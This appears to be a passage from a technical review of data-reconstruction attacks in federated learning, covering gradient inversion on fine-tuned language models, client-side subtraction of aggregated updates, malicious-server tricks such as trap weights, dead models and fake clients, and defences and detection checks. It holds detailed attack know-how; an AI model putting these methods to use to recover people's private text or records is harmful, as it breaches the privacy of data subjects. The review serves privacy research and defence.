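Secure aggregation blocks the honest-but-curious attacks as tested, because those attacks need a single client's update. The malicious server can get around it. Sami and colleagues sent the crafted LoRA matrices to their target and all-zero matrices to the other clients, whose gradients were then zero. The sum contained only the target's gradients, and with 100 clients the server still recovered all 16 tokens. This works only if the clients cannot check that they all received the same model.

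### Whether any deployment meets these conditions

| | FedSpy-LLM (April 2026) | TIGER (June 2026) | MineGrad (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Honest-but-curious | Honest-but-curious | Malicious |
| Batch size | 1 to 128 | 1 to 16 | 1 to 64 |
| Tokens per text | Up to 256 | 8 to 256 | Mostly 16 or 32 |
| Local steps behind the update | One | One | One |
| Needs to see a single client's update | Yes | Yes | No, if it can send clients different models |
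| Result with clipping | Weaker | Not tested | Fails |
| Result with noise | Slightly weaker at 0.00001 | Depends on batch size and noise level | Works up to 1 |
| Result with secure aggregation | Not tested | Not tested | Works |

None of these papers identifies a running system that meets the conditions for its attack, and all the updates were simulated. Meerza and colleagues mention law and healthcare as fields that use federated fine-tuning, but their source for law is a research benchmark. *TIGER* cites FATE-LLM, a framework that its developers call industrial-grade, but the framework's existence doesn't show whether anyone uses it to train on private text, or with what settings.

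Gboard is a well-documented case of federated language-model training, but it meets only some of the attacks' conditions. Google's servers could read individual updates for most of the 2023 models, as the honest-but-curious attacks require. But those models are small LSTMs, and phones took several steps on all their eligible text. An LSTM's input layer is also linear, so an attacker could try a similar span check on it. However, the keyboard model's word vectors have only 96 numbers, too few for the check to separate typed words from others when an average phone holds about 400 sentences. The bias attack on the same model is not limited by the size of the word vectors.

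The closest match would be a handful of organisations that fine-tune a large model together, send an update after every small batch, and let the server read each one. Their training would work without secure aggregation, and large models often use so much memory that batches have to be small. A client that joined every round would also send an update from a new batch each time. Its whole archive might be far too large for the span check, but each batch would be small enough.

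## Recovering other participants' text from the combined update

The attacks on larger language models in the previous section need a server that can read one client's update or tamper with the model. In 2026, Shrikanth and colleagues showed that an ordinary client can also recover other clients' text. Their attacker takes part in training as instructed and sees only the new versions of the shared model that every client receives. These leaks matter most when the clients are organisations that are not allowed to share records with one another. Sweden's privacy regulator raised this concern about a hospital project.

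### Isolating the other clients' contribution

The attacker keeps two consecutive versions of the model, $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$. If the server averages the clients' gradients and takes one step with learning rate $\eta$, the average gradient is $G = (\theta_t - \theta_{t+1})/\eta$. The attacker also knows its own gradient, $g_a$. With $c$ clients in the round, the average gradient of the others is

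$$R = \frac{cG - g_a}{c - 1}.$$

Suppose four clients have gradients of 2, 5, −1 and 6 for one parameter, and the 6 is the attacker's. The average is 3, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the parameter falls by 0.03. The attacker divides 0.03 by 0.01 to get 3, then calculates (4 × 3 − 6) / 3 = 2, which is the average of the other three gradients. The attacker still can't tell which client contributed what.

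Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) described this subtraction in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* and inferred facts about other participants' data, such as when a particular person first appeared in their photos. Wilson, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data*, used successive models to reconstruct images in federations of two, four and eight clients, with 16 images each. They assumed that the attacker knew the labels and that each client reused one batch for all its local steps.

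Some other client-side attacks, such as those in *Client-side Gradient Inversion Against Federated Learning from Poisoning* (2023) and *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025), require the attacker to send manipulated updates, which a server might notice. The attacker in the 2026 paper sends normal updates, so the server has nothing unusual to detect.

### Recovering one sentence at a time

DAGER, the span check from 2024, fails once the number of tokens approaches the model's hidden dimension, and a combined update usually contains far more tokens than that. But the update is still a weighted sum of the gradients of individual sentences. An attacker who identifies one sentence with certainty can calculate its gradient, subtract it and continue with a simpler sum. The attack repeats four steps:

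1. **Find the tokens.** In many models, only tokens that occurred have a non-zero gradient in their row of the input layer. In one test, this step found 866 of 921 tokens and no false ones.
2. **Propose sentences.** The attacker starts a sentence with each token and extends it one token at a time, keeping the four best versions at each length. The output layer also has a row for each token. If a token followed a certain phrase in the clients' text, the gradient of its row includes the model's internal state after reading that phrase. The attacker therefore runs each partial sentence through the model and looks for rows that match the resulting state, with a small bonus for fluent language.
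3. **Verify them.** For each distinct token in a proposed sentence, the attacker calculates the gradient that the sentence would produce on its own and checks whether the observed gradient is a multiple of it. The same multiple has to fit in two places in the model. The attacker accepts the sentence if at least three tokens pass with nearly equal multiples. One of them must be near the end, which rules out unfinished sentences.
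4. **Subtract them.** The attacker subtracts the gradients of all verified sentences, each scaled by its multiple, and returns to the first step. The attack ends when a pass finds nothing new.

Subtraction helps because sentences share words. Suppose two sentences contain "fever" and contribute 3 and 4 to one number in the gradient for that word. The attacker sees only the total, 7, which matches neither sentence's contribution. But if the first sentence has enough words that no other sentence uses, the attacker can verify it from those words and subtract its contribution of 3, leaving the 4 that matches the second sentence.

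In a test with 128 film reviews, the first pass recovered 51 and seven more passes recovered another 49. The researchers recovered none without the comparison with the output layer, and 48 without the fluency bonus.

### Test results

Shrikanth and colleagues simulated clients that fine-tuned Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M or GPT-J-6B, which are openly available models with hidden dimensions of 768, 1,024 and 4,096 respectively. The text came from film reviews, emails from the energy company Enron, and medical articles. In the main tests, 4 to 32 clients each contributed 8 to 128 sentences of 8 or 16 tokens, so each combined update covered between 256 and 65,536 tokens.

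These are the numbers of sentences recovered exactly from Pythia-160M, with 16 tokens per sentence:

| Text | From 128 sentences | From 512 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100 (78%) | 42 (8%) |
| Enron emails | 123 (96%) | 48 (9%) |
| Medical articles | 117 (91%) | 76 (15%) |

The number of tokens is 2.7 times the hidden dimension in the smaller updates and 10.7 times in the larger ones. The paper's headline result is a recovery rate of up to 80.2% when the number of tokens is up to four times the hidden dimension. The 80.2% figure probably applies at four times the hidden dimension, since the rate for emails was higher at 2.7 times. The recovery rate approaches zero in the largest updates.

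Spreading the same text over more clients made little difference to how much the attack recovered. With 512 film reviews of eight tokens each, it recovered 43.2% when 64 clients had eight reviews each and 40.8% when four clients had 128 each. The number of clients is therefore a poor guide to safety unless we also know how much text each one contributes. Gboard's rounds are far outside this range in both the number of clients and the amount of text per client.

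The abstract also claims 100% precision, meaning that every sentence the attack accepts is correct. That was true in tests on short film reviews, where the researchers varied the number of clients and the batch size. With 32 emails, recovery was complete at lengths of 16 to 48 tokens, but precision was 80% at 64 tokens and 66.7% at 96. An attacker reading longer documents would therefore get some false sentences among the real ones.

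The recovered emails included names with phone numbers, a street address and a mention of a doctor's appointment. These details can identify a person even when the attacker doesn't know which client supplied the text. However, Pythia and GPT-J were both trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes Enron emails and medical articles, so the fluency bonus may have helped more than it would with unseen private text.

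The attack takes little compute. It recovered at least 90.6% of 32 eight-token sentences in 34 to 69 seconds on a single data-centre graphics processor. With 64 sentences of 16 tokens, it recovered at least 84.4% in 11 to 19 minutes.

*SOMP* looks for a small set of candidate sentences whose gradients add up to the observed one. It compares this method with DAGER, FILM and a newer server-side attack by Li and Li (2026), none of which recovered a single exact sentence in any test. That result exaggerates the difference, because DAGER cannot recover a sentence's last token when the model is learning to predict the next token, so it scores zero even if everything else is right. *SOMP* also ran FILM without the extra training that its original tests relied on, and reimplemented the third attack without access to the original code. But *SOMP*'s method also led in almost all settings on measures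 that give credit for partly correct sentences, so its advantage is probably real.

### Conditions for the attack

The most restrictive condition is the model's design. In a standard transformer layer, attention mixes information between tokens before a small network processes each position. Pythia and GPT-J use parallel layers, where attention and the small network receive the same input. In the first layer, the input at each position depends on only one token. The attacker can calculate this input for any token and use it to separate the tokens' shares of the gradient, which provides one of the two checks in the verification step.

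Shrikanth and colleagues have only a reduced version of the attack, without that check, for models with the standard design, which include Llama and many other popular models. On GPT-2, the reduced attack recovered 15 of 96 sentences in the smallest tests, 6 of 384 when each update combined 128 sentences, and none when each combined 512. Of the 57 sentences it accepted, 19 were wrong. On Mistral-7B, a larger standard model, it recovered 7 of 32 film reviews.

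GPT-2 also uses the same parameters for its input and output layers, so nearly every token's row has a non-zero gradient. The attacker has to keep the 4,096 rows with the largest gradients, and in one test only 875 of them belonged to real tokens. Small models meant for phones commonly share parameters in this way.

The attack also assumes full fine-tuning, in which clients train every parameter. A client that used LoRA, or froze the word vectors as Meerza and colleagues say is typical, would not send the gradients that the first step uses. This would block the attack as designed, though a different attack might use the gradients the client still sends.

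The other assumptions are easier to meet. An attacker who doesn't know the learning rate could subtract its own parameter change from the total and leave the result in those units, because the verification step fits a scaling factor anyway. It would still need to know how many clients took part, or how much weight the server gave the attacker's update. When the server weighted clients by the size of their data, the attack still recovered 101 of 128 reviews.

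Recovery fell to zero with FedAdam, in which the server rescales each parameter's change using the size of its gradients. In the first round, large and small gradients therefore produce steps of almost equal size, which destroys the proportions the attacker checks. The researchers caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might still work.

In the basic set-up, each client sends one raw gradient. The researchers also tried 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps, and recovery did not change. If the steps are small, the model hardly changes, so several steps on the same text add up to nearly a multiple of the original gradient. Larger steps should weaken the match, and Li and Li found a slight effect of this kind in their server-side attack on GPT-2. With ten passes over the data, a tenfold higher learning rate lowered the ROUGE-1 score from 99.8 to about 95.

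All these updates were simulated, and Shrikanth and colleagues do not identify a running federation that meets the conditions.

### Why secure aggregation does not stop a fellow client

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but this attacker doesn't need them. Bonawitz and colleagues promise only that participants learn nothing about each other's values "except what is learnable from the aggregate value itself". *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) has a matching rule for collusion, under which the server and any clients that share their inputs with it may learn whatever follows from the total and those inputs. In the four-client example, the total is 12 and the attacker's input is 6, so the attacker can work out, without breaking the protocol, that the others' gradients add up to 6.

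*Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022), which proposes one of these protocols, acknowledges that all participants see the intermediate models. It says that hiding them would require clients to train on encrypted models, which could add a large overhead for deep networks.

Adding clients reduces what the combined update reveals about each one. In *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022) derive an upper limit on this leakage for FedSGD that falls in proportion to the number of users. In their experiments, leakage increased with the number of training rounds. This limit may still be too high to protect a sentence, because 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 take only about 250 bits to encode, while an update to Pythia-160M contains about 160 million numbers.

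In *SRATTA*, Marchand, Loeb and colleagues (2023) at the medical AI company Owkin recovered records from aggregated models alone and grouped those that came from the same client. Secure aggregation should at least make it harder to tell which client a record came from, but this grouping weakens that protection too. If the attacker can trace one record to a particular hospital, the rest of its group must come from there as well. The method needs a model with a fully connected first layer, which suits tabular data better than text or most medical images.

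### Adding noise before sharing the model

Noise that the server adds after summing protects clients from one another, because they see only the noisy model, but it doesn't hide updates from the server. If the server adds 0.6 to the average of 3 in the four-client example, the attacker calculates (4 × 3.6 − 6) / 3 = 2.8 instead of 2 and doesn't know the size of the error. A differential privacy guarantee still holds after the subtraction, because it limits what anyone can learn from the released model by any calculation.

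Every level of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tested reduced exact recovery from 100 reviews to zero. Clipping alone had no effect, since the attack fits a separate multiple for each sentence. The noise result is encouraging, but the verification step accepts only very small errors, and a more tolerant attack could recover more. Li and Li attacked single film reviews on GPT-2 and still achieved a ROUGE-1 score of 78.1 with noise of 0.00001. The score fell to 26.7 with ten times as much noise and to 9.6 with fifty times as much. Neither paper tested a full differential privacy system, with clipping and a calculated guarantee.

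Such a guarantee is hardest to provide in the small federations where this attack works best. With four hospitals instead of thousands of phones, the noise that hides one participant can overwhelm what the other three contribute. When Melis and colleagues tried to protect whole participants, their model failed to learn. Hospitals could instead add the smaller amount of noise needed to hide any single record. That would limit the recovery of one patient's note, but Melis and colleagues point out that it doesn't stop one participant from inferring a property that many of another's records share.

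## When the server alters the model to extract data

Unlike an honest-but-curious server, a malicious server can influence what a client's update contains, because the client computes the update from the model the server sends. The server can design the model so that records don't mix, send different models to different clients, or choose whose updates go into a sum. Sami and colleagues did the first two with a rewritten language model, but the methods are older and also work on images and tabular data.

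### Keeping records apart inside an update

A linear unit reveals a single record if the unit's error signal is zero for every other record, and a server that sets the weights can make this happen often. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which passes on a unit's positive outputs and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit's output for a record is negative, that record adds nothing to the unit's gradient.

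*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) exploits this by adding a layer to the front of the model. Every unit in the layer has the same weights, so they all measure the same property, such as an image's average brightness. Their biases differ, so each unit switches on at a different brightness. The server also gives every unit the same influence on the rest of the network, so a record produces the same error signal in every unit it switches on.

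Take the two records from the introduction, (2, 5) and (4, 1), with error signals of 0.1 and 0.3, and add a third, (6, 4), with an error signal of 0.2. Treat each as a picture with two pixels. Their average brightness is 3.5, 2.5 and 5. The server sets up three units:

| Unit | Switches on above | Records that switch it on | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | All three | (2.6, 1.6) | 0.6 |
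| B | 3 | (2, 5) and (6, 4) | (1.4, 1.3) | 0.3 |
| C | 4 | (6, 4) | (1.2, 0.8) | 0.2 |

Dividing A's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives about (4.3, 2.7), a mixture of all three records. Subtracting B's gradients from A's leaves a weight gradient of (1.2, 0.3) and a bias gradient of 0.3, and dividing the first by the second gives one record, (4, 1). Subtracting C's gradients from B's and dividing in the same way gives another, (2, 5). C's gradients need no subtraction, and dividing them gives the last, (6, 4).

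The gap between two thresholds is a bin. If two records fall into the same bin, the server gets only a mixture of them. When $n$ records fall independently into $k$ equally likely bins, the probability that a given record has a bin to itself is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{n-1}.$$

With 64 records and 128 equally likely brightness bins, each record has a 61% chance of being alone in its bin. To make the bins equally likely, the server needs a rough estimate of how brightness varies across the clients' images, which it can get from a small sample of similar images.

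Fowl and colleagues put a 128-bin layer in front of a ResNet-18 and recovered most of a batch of 64 photographs almost perfectly. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 75.75 decibels, compared with 12.93 for an earlier search-based attack on batches of only eight. Recovering most of a larger batch takes more bins and a larger layer, but a single narrow bin is enough to extract one record. With about 1% more parameters, they extracted a photograph of a minibus from a batch of 16,384. Its licence plate was readable and could have identified the owner.

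In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch and colleagues avoid the added layer and the identical weights by using what they call trap weights. They fill a random half of each unit's weights with negative values and the other half with matching positive values, slightly shrunk. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, so for most records the negative half outweighs the positive half and the unit stays off. Because the halves are random, different records switch on different units.

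They measured how many records they could recover exactly from a batch of 100, using a layer of 1,000 units:

| Data | Ordinary random weights | Trap weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | About 6% | 54.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | About 26% | 54.0% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | About 22% | 45.7% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | About 25% | 65.4% |

The paper's abstract reports more than 50% for ImageNet, which requires 3,000 units according to the detailed results. The middle column shows how many records an honest-but-curious server could recover without changing anything. This applies only to models whose first trainable layer, after any word vectors, is fully connected. If an image model starts with convolutions, the server must first rewrite the filters to pass the image through unchanged.

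Those rewritten filters lose their effect after little training. With a convolutional network and ImageNet, the reconstructions were nearly exact after clients made one pass over their data but far from the originals after two. Recovery from a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 held steady, at 58% after one pass and 62% after five. Fowl and colleagues designed a version of their layer for several local steps and could still identify about 70% of 64 images after eight steps, at a very low learning rate of 0.0001.

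Averaging over more data is a bigger obstacle for trap weights. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 batches of handwritten digits, recovery fell from 54% to 2%. The server therefore has a strong reason to isolate one client's update, which secure aggregation is supposed to prevent.

### Different models for different clients

Secure aggregation protects the updates that clients add to the sum, but those updates depend on the model, which the server controls. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows how a server can use this control to make every update except one contribute nothing to the total.

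The server sends its target the ordinary model and sends every other client a "dead" one, with the weights of its ReLU layers set to zero and their biases to zero or less. These layers output zero for any input, so their gradients are zero too. In the earlier example of four clients with gradients of 2, 5, −1 and 6, secure aggregation reveals only the total, 12. If the first three receive the dead model, they send zeros, and the total is 6, the fourth client's gradient.

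In FedAvg, the other clients return the dead model unchanged, so the server can isolate the target's update by subtracting the copies it sent from the aggregate. The attack works with any number of clients and doesn't break the cryptography. The server can also send the target a model with trap weights, so that the isolated update reveals more.

Clients with the dead model could easily notice that their whole update was zero and drop out. If they all did, the protocol could not finish and the target would be safe. Pasquini and colleagues also describe a version that is much harder to notice, in which the server suppresses only two parameters in the other clients' models and trains the target's model so that those two receive a gradient only if a particular image is in the batch. Zeros are common in ordinary gradients, so two more would not stand out. In tests on a ResNet-20, the server could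 detect whether the image was present with about 99% accuracy for batches of up to 128. The attack can confirm that a client has an image the server already has, but it can't reconstruct an unknown one.

Clients could defend themselves by comparing fingerprints of the models they received. But they normally communicate only through the server, which could replace the fingerprints with matching ones, so clients would have to sign them. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) attributes the attack to clients' failure to validate the parameters they receive, and recommends checking that everyone has the same model. That check wouldn't help if the server sent the same malicious model to everyone.

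### Surrounding one client with fake ones

Dead models don't defeat distributed differential privacy, because clients add their noise even when their gradient is zero. Boenisch and colleagues (2023) get around this with fake clients that send zeros without noise. The target then has only its own share of the noise to protect it. In a round of 1,000 clients, the standard deviation of that share is about 3% of what the target would need to protect itself alone.

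Trap weights weaken even this protection. They can capture the same record in many units, up to 70 out of 1,000 in one test, and the server can average the copies to reduce the noise. Clipping also helps less than it should, because it limits the size of a whole layer's gradient rather than each unit's. The server can give a few units large gradients and the rest small ones, which keeps the total under the limit while leaving the records in those few units clear.

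The attack works best when almost all the other clients are fake. The researchers simulated rounds of 50 clients, each with 20 small photographs, and varied the number of real ones:

| Real clients in the round, including the target | Target's records recovered individually |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 40 | 0% |

(The paper's text gives 95% for the first row.) Google trained its 2023 keyboard models on at least 6,500 phones per round. Google researchers once added 189 devices to Gboard's training, which would be too few to isolate anyone in a round of that size. But a malicious operator could choose smaller rounds or tell its server to accept simulated phones as genuine.

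In Gboard, Google's server could assign phones to training populations individually, so it could have put one person's phone in a group of fake ones. Suliman and colleagues, at Trinity College Dublin and IBM, also found a way to bypass aggregation. Before training, the server could send a phone a task to check whether the phone was eligible. The task specified a model, a local dataset and a computation to run, and the phone sent the result back without aggregation.

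The researchers did not extract any text this way, and they did not find that Google had misused either feature. They analyzed a 2023 version of Gboard. Google designed its 2026 system to leave the server less discretion, and outsiders can inspect that system's training program.

### Whether clients would notice

Sceptics such as Du and colleagues expect clients to spot a manipulated model easily. Several recent studies have tested this expectation or analysed it in detail.

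Added layers are the easiest to catch. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, point out that the standard loading functions in PyTorch and TensorFlow put the server's parameters into a model the client has already defined. If the server's file contains an extra layer, the software either reports an error or ignores that layer. This protection works only if the client has its own definition of the model. In Google's original design, phones download the training program along with the model, so the server supplies both. Fowl and colleagues also note that a server could include the extra layer from the start, let it train normally, and change its weights only in the round it wants to attack.

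Wang and Li propose that the client check for altered parameters by first training for five steps on 128 of its own records and watching for abnormal changes in the most vulnerable layers. Their anomaly score stayed below 4,000 in normal training but reached nearly 100 billion under an older attack that manipulates the final layer. The check took less than a second, but they ran it on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card rather than on a phone.

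Some researchers conclude that attacks cannot be both highly effective and stealthy. The strongest challenge to this conclusion is SEER, an attack that Garov and colleagues published in 2024 and designed to avoid detection. The server trains the model together with a secret decoder instead of setting the weights by hand. The decoder cancels out the gradients of all records except one with a chosen property, such as the darkest image in the batch. Ordinary checks of the gradient find nothing unusual, because no record dominates it until the server applies the decoder.

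SEER isolates a single image more than 90% of the time, even from batches of 512, whereas Wang and Li calculate that a fixed bin would catch exactly one image only about 37% of the time. They attribute the difference to batch normalisation, which makes each image's internal values depend on the rest of the batch and so allows the model to isolate the darkest image. Many newer models instead normalise each record separately. Wang and Li also argue that several local training steps would overwrite the server's changes. Both points limit SEER, but the server often chooses the architecture and the number of steps, and could choose them to suit the attack.

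Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, call that analysis of SEER mainly theoretical. They ran experiments on SEER and three other attacks described as stealthy. In two of those three, the server alters existing layers by hand. One sorts records into bins late in the network and uses a decoder to turn its internal summaries back into images. The other pairs up units so that at most one unit in each pair responds to a record.

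The fourth attack, Geminio (2025), lets the attacker describe the images they want in words, such as "human faces". The server uses a vision-language model to find matching images in its own dataset, then trains the shared model to have a high loss on similar images and a low loss on everything else. Matching images therefore dominate the client's gradient, and the server can reconstruct them with an ordinary search.

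Carletti and colleagues report that clients can effectively detect all four attacks. The two that alter layers by hand leave unlikely patterns, such as units with identical or proportional weights, which a client can find before it trains. SEER and Geminio leave no such pattern but damage the model. When the server substituted a manipulated model in round 150, accuracy on the client's own 64 records collapsed. The proposed check compares the client's losses under the new model with its losses under the last model it trained, and raises an alarm if at least two of four statistics jump.

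The comparison requires a model from an earlier round. A hospital that takes part every round would have one, but a phone that takes part only once would not. A server could also attack in the first round, when no client has an earlier model. Alarms are most reliable when the client has seen many normal rounds, because it can then set its thresholds to avoid false alarms.

*No More Guessing*, published in April 2026, describes an attack better suited to hospitals' data. It targets tables of numbers, where an attacker can't tell by eye whether a reconstructed record is correct. The server divides the records into bins and narrows the bins over several rounds. An algebraic test shows when a bin holds exactly one record, so the server knows which reconstructions are correct. An earlier attack by the same group recovered up to 1,024 ImageNet images from one batch in ten rounds, but could not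 certify its results this way.

The attack in *No More Guessing* needs no sample of similar data and adds no layers, but it requires clients to compute one gradient on their full batch and to apply the server's parameters without checking them. It also gives many units the same weights, so the pattern check by Carletti and colleagues would probably catch it.

The sceptics are therefore largely right about clients that run such checks, at least for the attacks studied so far. But a phone runs these checks only if the maker of its client software includes them.

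### Why not simply change the app?

An operator that also writes the app seems to have no need to alter the model, because it could get the same data more easily by changing the app. Gboard, for example, handles every word its users type, so Google could release a version that uploads the text.

Altering the model could, however, be easier to hide than altering the app. A new version of an app normally reaches many people, and outsiders can save a copy and examine it, whereas the server can send a malicious model to one phone for one round. Boenisch and colleagues assume a server that misbehaves only occasionally, partly because this is harder to notice and partly because the normal rounds still produce a useful model.

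The objection is weakest when someone other than the app's maker supplies the model. Fowl and colleagues had in mind an organisation using a training service that lets it choose the model but not the code on people's devices. The organisation can't program the devices to send people's data, so a malicious model may be its only way to get that data. Suliman and colleagues add that the suppliers could be many app developers in countries with different rules, and that even Google and Apple struggle to police developers. The training service could protect users by checking every model before sending it out.

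Hospitals can be in a similar position if they run their own client software and an outside company runs the server. The company cannot change that software, so manipulating the model could expose patient records it could not otherwise access. But these hospitals can inspect the models they receive.

An insider may also control the server without being able to release a new app. The few colluding employees whom Boenisch and colleagues describe would need approval only for a change to the server's code. Secure aggregation protects users from employees who can only read the server's data, but not from those who can send out dead models or add fake clients.

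Legal compulsion is a more speculative case. An operator that receives only aggregates can tell a court that it doesn't hold a particular person's data. That answer is less convincing if the operator could obtain the data by sending that person an altered model. Whether a court or security agency could order this would depend on the country's law. The authority might instead demand a modified app, but that might be harder to confine to one person and keep secret.

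Operators could make it harder to target individual clients by publishing each version of the shared model in a record that nobody can alter, as Boenisch and colleagues suggest. Clients could then confirm that they have the same model as everyone else. Outsiders would also see every intermediate version, but the researchers consider this acceptable because hundreds or thousands of clients already receive the model in each round. An operator could still give everyone the same malicious model, but others would have a permanent copy to examine.

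## Image attacks re-tested under realistic training settings

An honest-but-curious server can't use altered models or fake clients, so it must work with the updates from ordinary training. The early image attacks succeeded under easy conditions, with few images, one local step and often an untrained model. Several groups have since repeated them without some of these conditions, and most conclude that the threat to images is limited. Two attacks published in 2025 suggest a greater threat. All of this work used simulated updates, and the main tests gave the attacker a single client's update without secure aggregation.

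### Batch normalisation and the client's mode

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers. In training mode, these layers rescale their values using the mean and spread of the current batch. In inference mode, which is meant for using a finished model, they instead use averages stored during earlier training.

Suppose a batch normalization layer receives the values 4 and 8. In training mode, it uses their mean of 6 and standard deviation of 2 to turn them into −1 and 1. If the second value rises to 10, the mean becomes 7 and the standard deviation 3, so the results are still −1 and 1. In inference mode, with a stored mean of 5 and standard deviation of 2, the results would change from −0.5 and 1.5 to −0.5 and 2.5. A real layer handles far more values, so training mode hides less of the difference, but each result still depends on all the values, which makes the attacker's search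 harder. This applies even to a single image, because the layer averages over positions within it.

A client normally trains its model in training mode. Wang and colleagues found that the published code for the 2020 attack by Geiping and colleagues put the client's model in inference mode, as did the code for two later attacks. They corrected this and tested the attack on ResNet-18 and ResNet-152, using small photographs. They recovered almost nothing on untrained models. On pre-trained models, the mode mattered less because a new batch's statistics resemble the stored averages, but the attack still recovered only fragments. From eight photographs, for example, they could make out a four-legged animal and a cup or jar.

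Attacks can still work in training mode. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) presents one for clients that train in this mode and return their updated averages to the server. The attack penalises fake images whose statistics don't match those averages. It recovered a recognisable chest X-ray from a client that had trained on only that image.

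Because those averages mostly reflect the server's own earlier values, Valadi and colleagues instead use the exact mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ of the client's batch at each layer $l$, which the server can work out from them. They look for an image $x$ that minimises

$$D(x) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(x) + \lambda_2 \sum_l \Big( \|\mu_l(x) - \mu_l\| + \|\sigma_l^2(x) - \sigma_l^2\| \Big).$$

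Here $D$ is the difference in direction between the fake and real gradients, and TV is the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties. The last term is standard in such attacks, and only the exact statistics in it are new. Calculating them works only if the client takes one local step.

Valadi and colleagues tested this on two versions of ResNet-18 that contain the same layers in a different order. The pre-activation version normalises its values and applies the ReLU function before each convolution. The post-activation version, the original design, does both after it. With batches of 16 small photographs in training mode, the attack recovered recognisable content from the pre-activation version but not from the post-activation one. When the client used inference mode, the post-activation version leaked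 too.

Structural similarity (SSIM) scores, which are 1 for identical images, reflect this contrast poorly. Exact statistics raised the score from 0.030 to 0.054 on the pre-activation model. The score was 0.041 on the post-activation model, although the result showed nothing recognisable. The researchers therefore judged success partly by eye, which makes their verdicts harder to check.

### Batch size, local steps and training stage

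Hatamizadeh and colleagues also tested how much data a client needs before it stops leaking. They simulated nine clients that trained a ResNet-18 to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, then repeated the experiment with retinal photographs. Eight clients had between 8 and 512 images each, in batches of four or eight, and made one pass over their data per round, while the ninth had a single image.

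The researchers started their search from an average chest X-ray from another dataset. A result that resembles a chest X-ray is therefore weak evidence of a leak, so they tested whether each result was closer to the client's image than the starting image was. Only the ninth client's results passed this test. Even a client that trained on eight X-rays, in two batches of four, showed no measurable leak.

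Du and colleagues varied the number of local steps directly. They measured the difference between images with LPIPS, which compares how a neural network represents them (lower means more alike), and counted anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. In one test, the client trained repeatedly on a single batch, and the attacker treated the whole update as one gradient:

| Local steps | LPIPS, 4 images (CIFAR-10) | LPIPS, 8 images (CIFAR-100) |
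|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.227 |

Du and colleagues then used a different batch for each step. By the third or fourth batch, the attacker could no longer reconstruct the CIFAR-10 images, and knowing the client's training settings barely helped.

Wang and colleagues found an exception when a client made several passes over one batch and the attacker imitated those passes. The update then seemed to reveal more than after a single pass, especially with ResNet-152. The number of steps is therefore an unreliable measure of safety if the client keeps reusing a few images.

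Du and colleagues also found that the attacks worked well only on images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels and in batches of fewer than about 30. Private details were often lost even when the overall picture was recovered. Reconstructed photographs of clocks, for example, showed the outline but the wrong time. In 2021, Huang and colleagues had similarly warned that batches smaller than 32 were not safe against the strongest attack, even with some weak defences.

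The studies differ on which training rounds are riskiest. Du and colleagues trained nine networks for 100 rounds and found that attacks worked only early on. With the VGG-11 network, the reconstructions stopped revealing anything after about 15 rounds. Hatamizadeh and colleagues got sharper images in later rounds and worse ones from a model trained from scratch. Their attack relied on batch statistics and a realistic starting image, which may explain the difference. For clients with more than one image, the sharper reconstructions looked like chest X-rays but did not match any in the training data.

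### Whether the gradient points towards the image

A failed search is ambiguous, because either the gradient lacks the necessary information or the search has missed it. Valadi and colleagues devised a test to help separate these explanations. It needs the true image $x^*$, so it is a tool for auditors rather than attackers:

1. Start from random noise $x_0$ and blend in the true image gradually, using $x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)x_0 + \alpha x^*$. At $\alpha = 0$ the picture is pure noise, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the true image.
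2. At points along this path, measure how much a small step towards the true image reduces the mismatch between gradients.
3. Take ten random steps of the same length from the same point, and check whether any of them reduces the mismatch more.
4. Repeat with ten different noise images and record how often a random step wins.

If no random step ever beats the step towards the image, the gradient points clearly towards the image, at least along this path. If the step towards the image were no better than a random one, at least one of the ten random steps would beat it 10 times out of 11 (91%).

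The researchers applied the test to three object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in a photograph and label them. They also ran the full attack under the conditions most favorable to the attacker, with one image, one local step, and the correct labels provided.

| Detector | Random step wins, training mode | Random step wins, inference mode | Result of the full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
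| YOLOv8-nano | 97% | 0% | Faint structure, in inference mode only |
| RetinaNet | 88% | 68% | Nothing recognisable |
| DETR | 91% | 91% | Nothing recognisable |

In training mode, a step towards the true image did about as well as a random step, or worse. It increased the mismatch at 36% to 52% of the points, so an attacker starting from noise would have had almost no information to guide the search.

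YOLOv8-nano's weakness in inference mode should matter less in practice because the model normally trains in training mode, but the researchers tested it only with random weights. RetinaNet resisted the attack in both modes, including inference mode, which uses fixed normalisation statistics as developers usually do when fine-tuning it.

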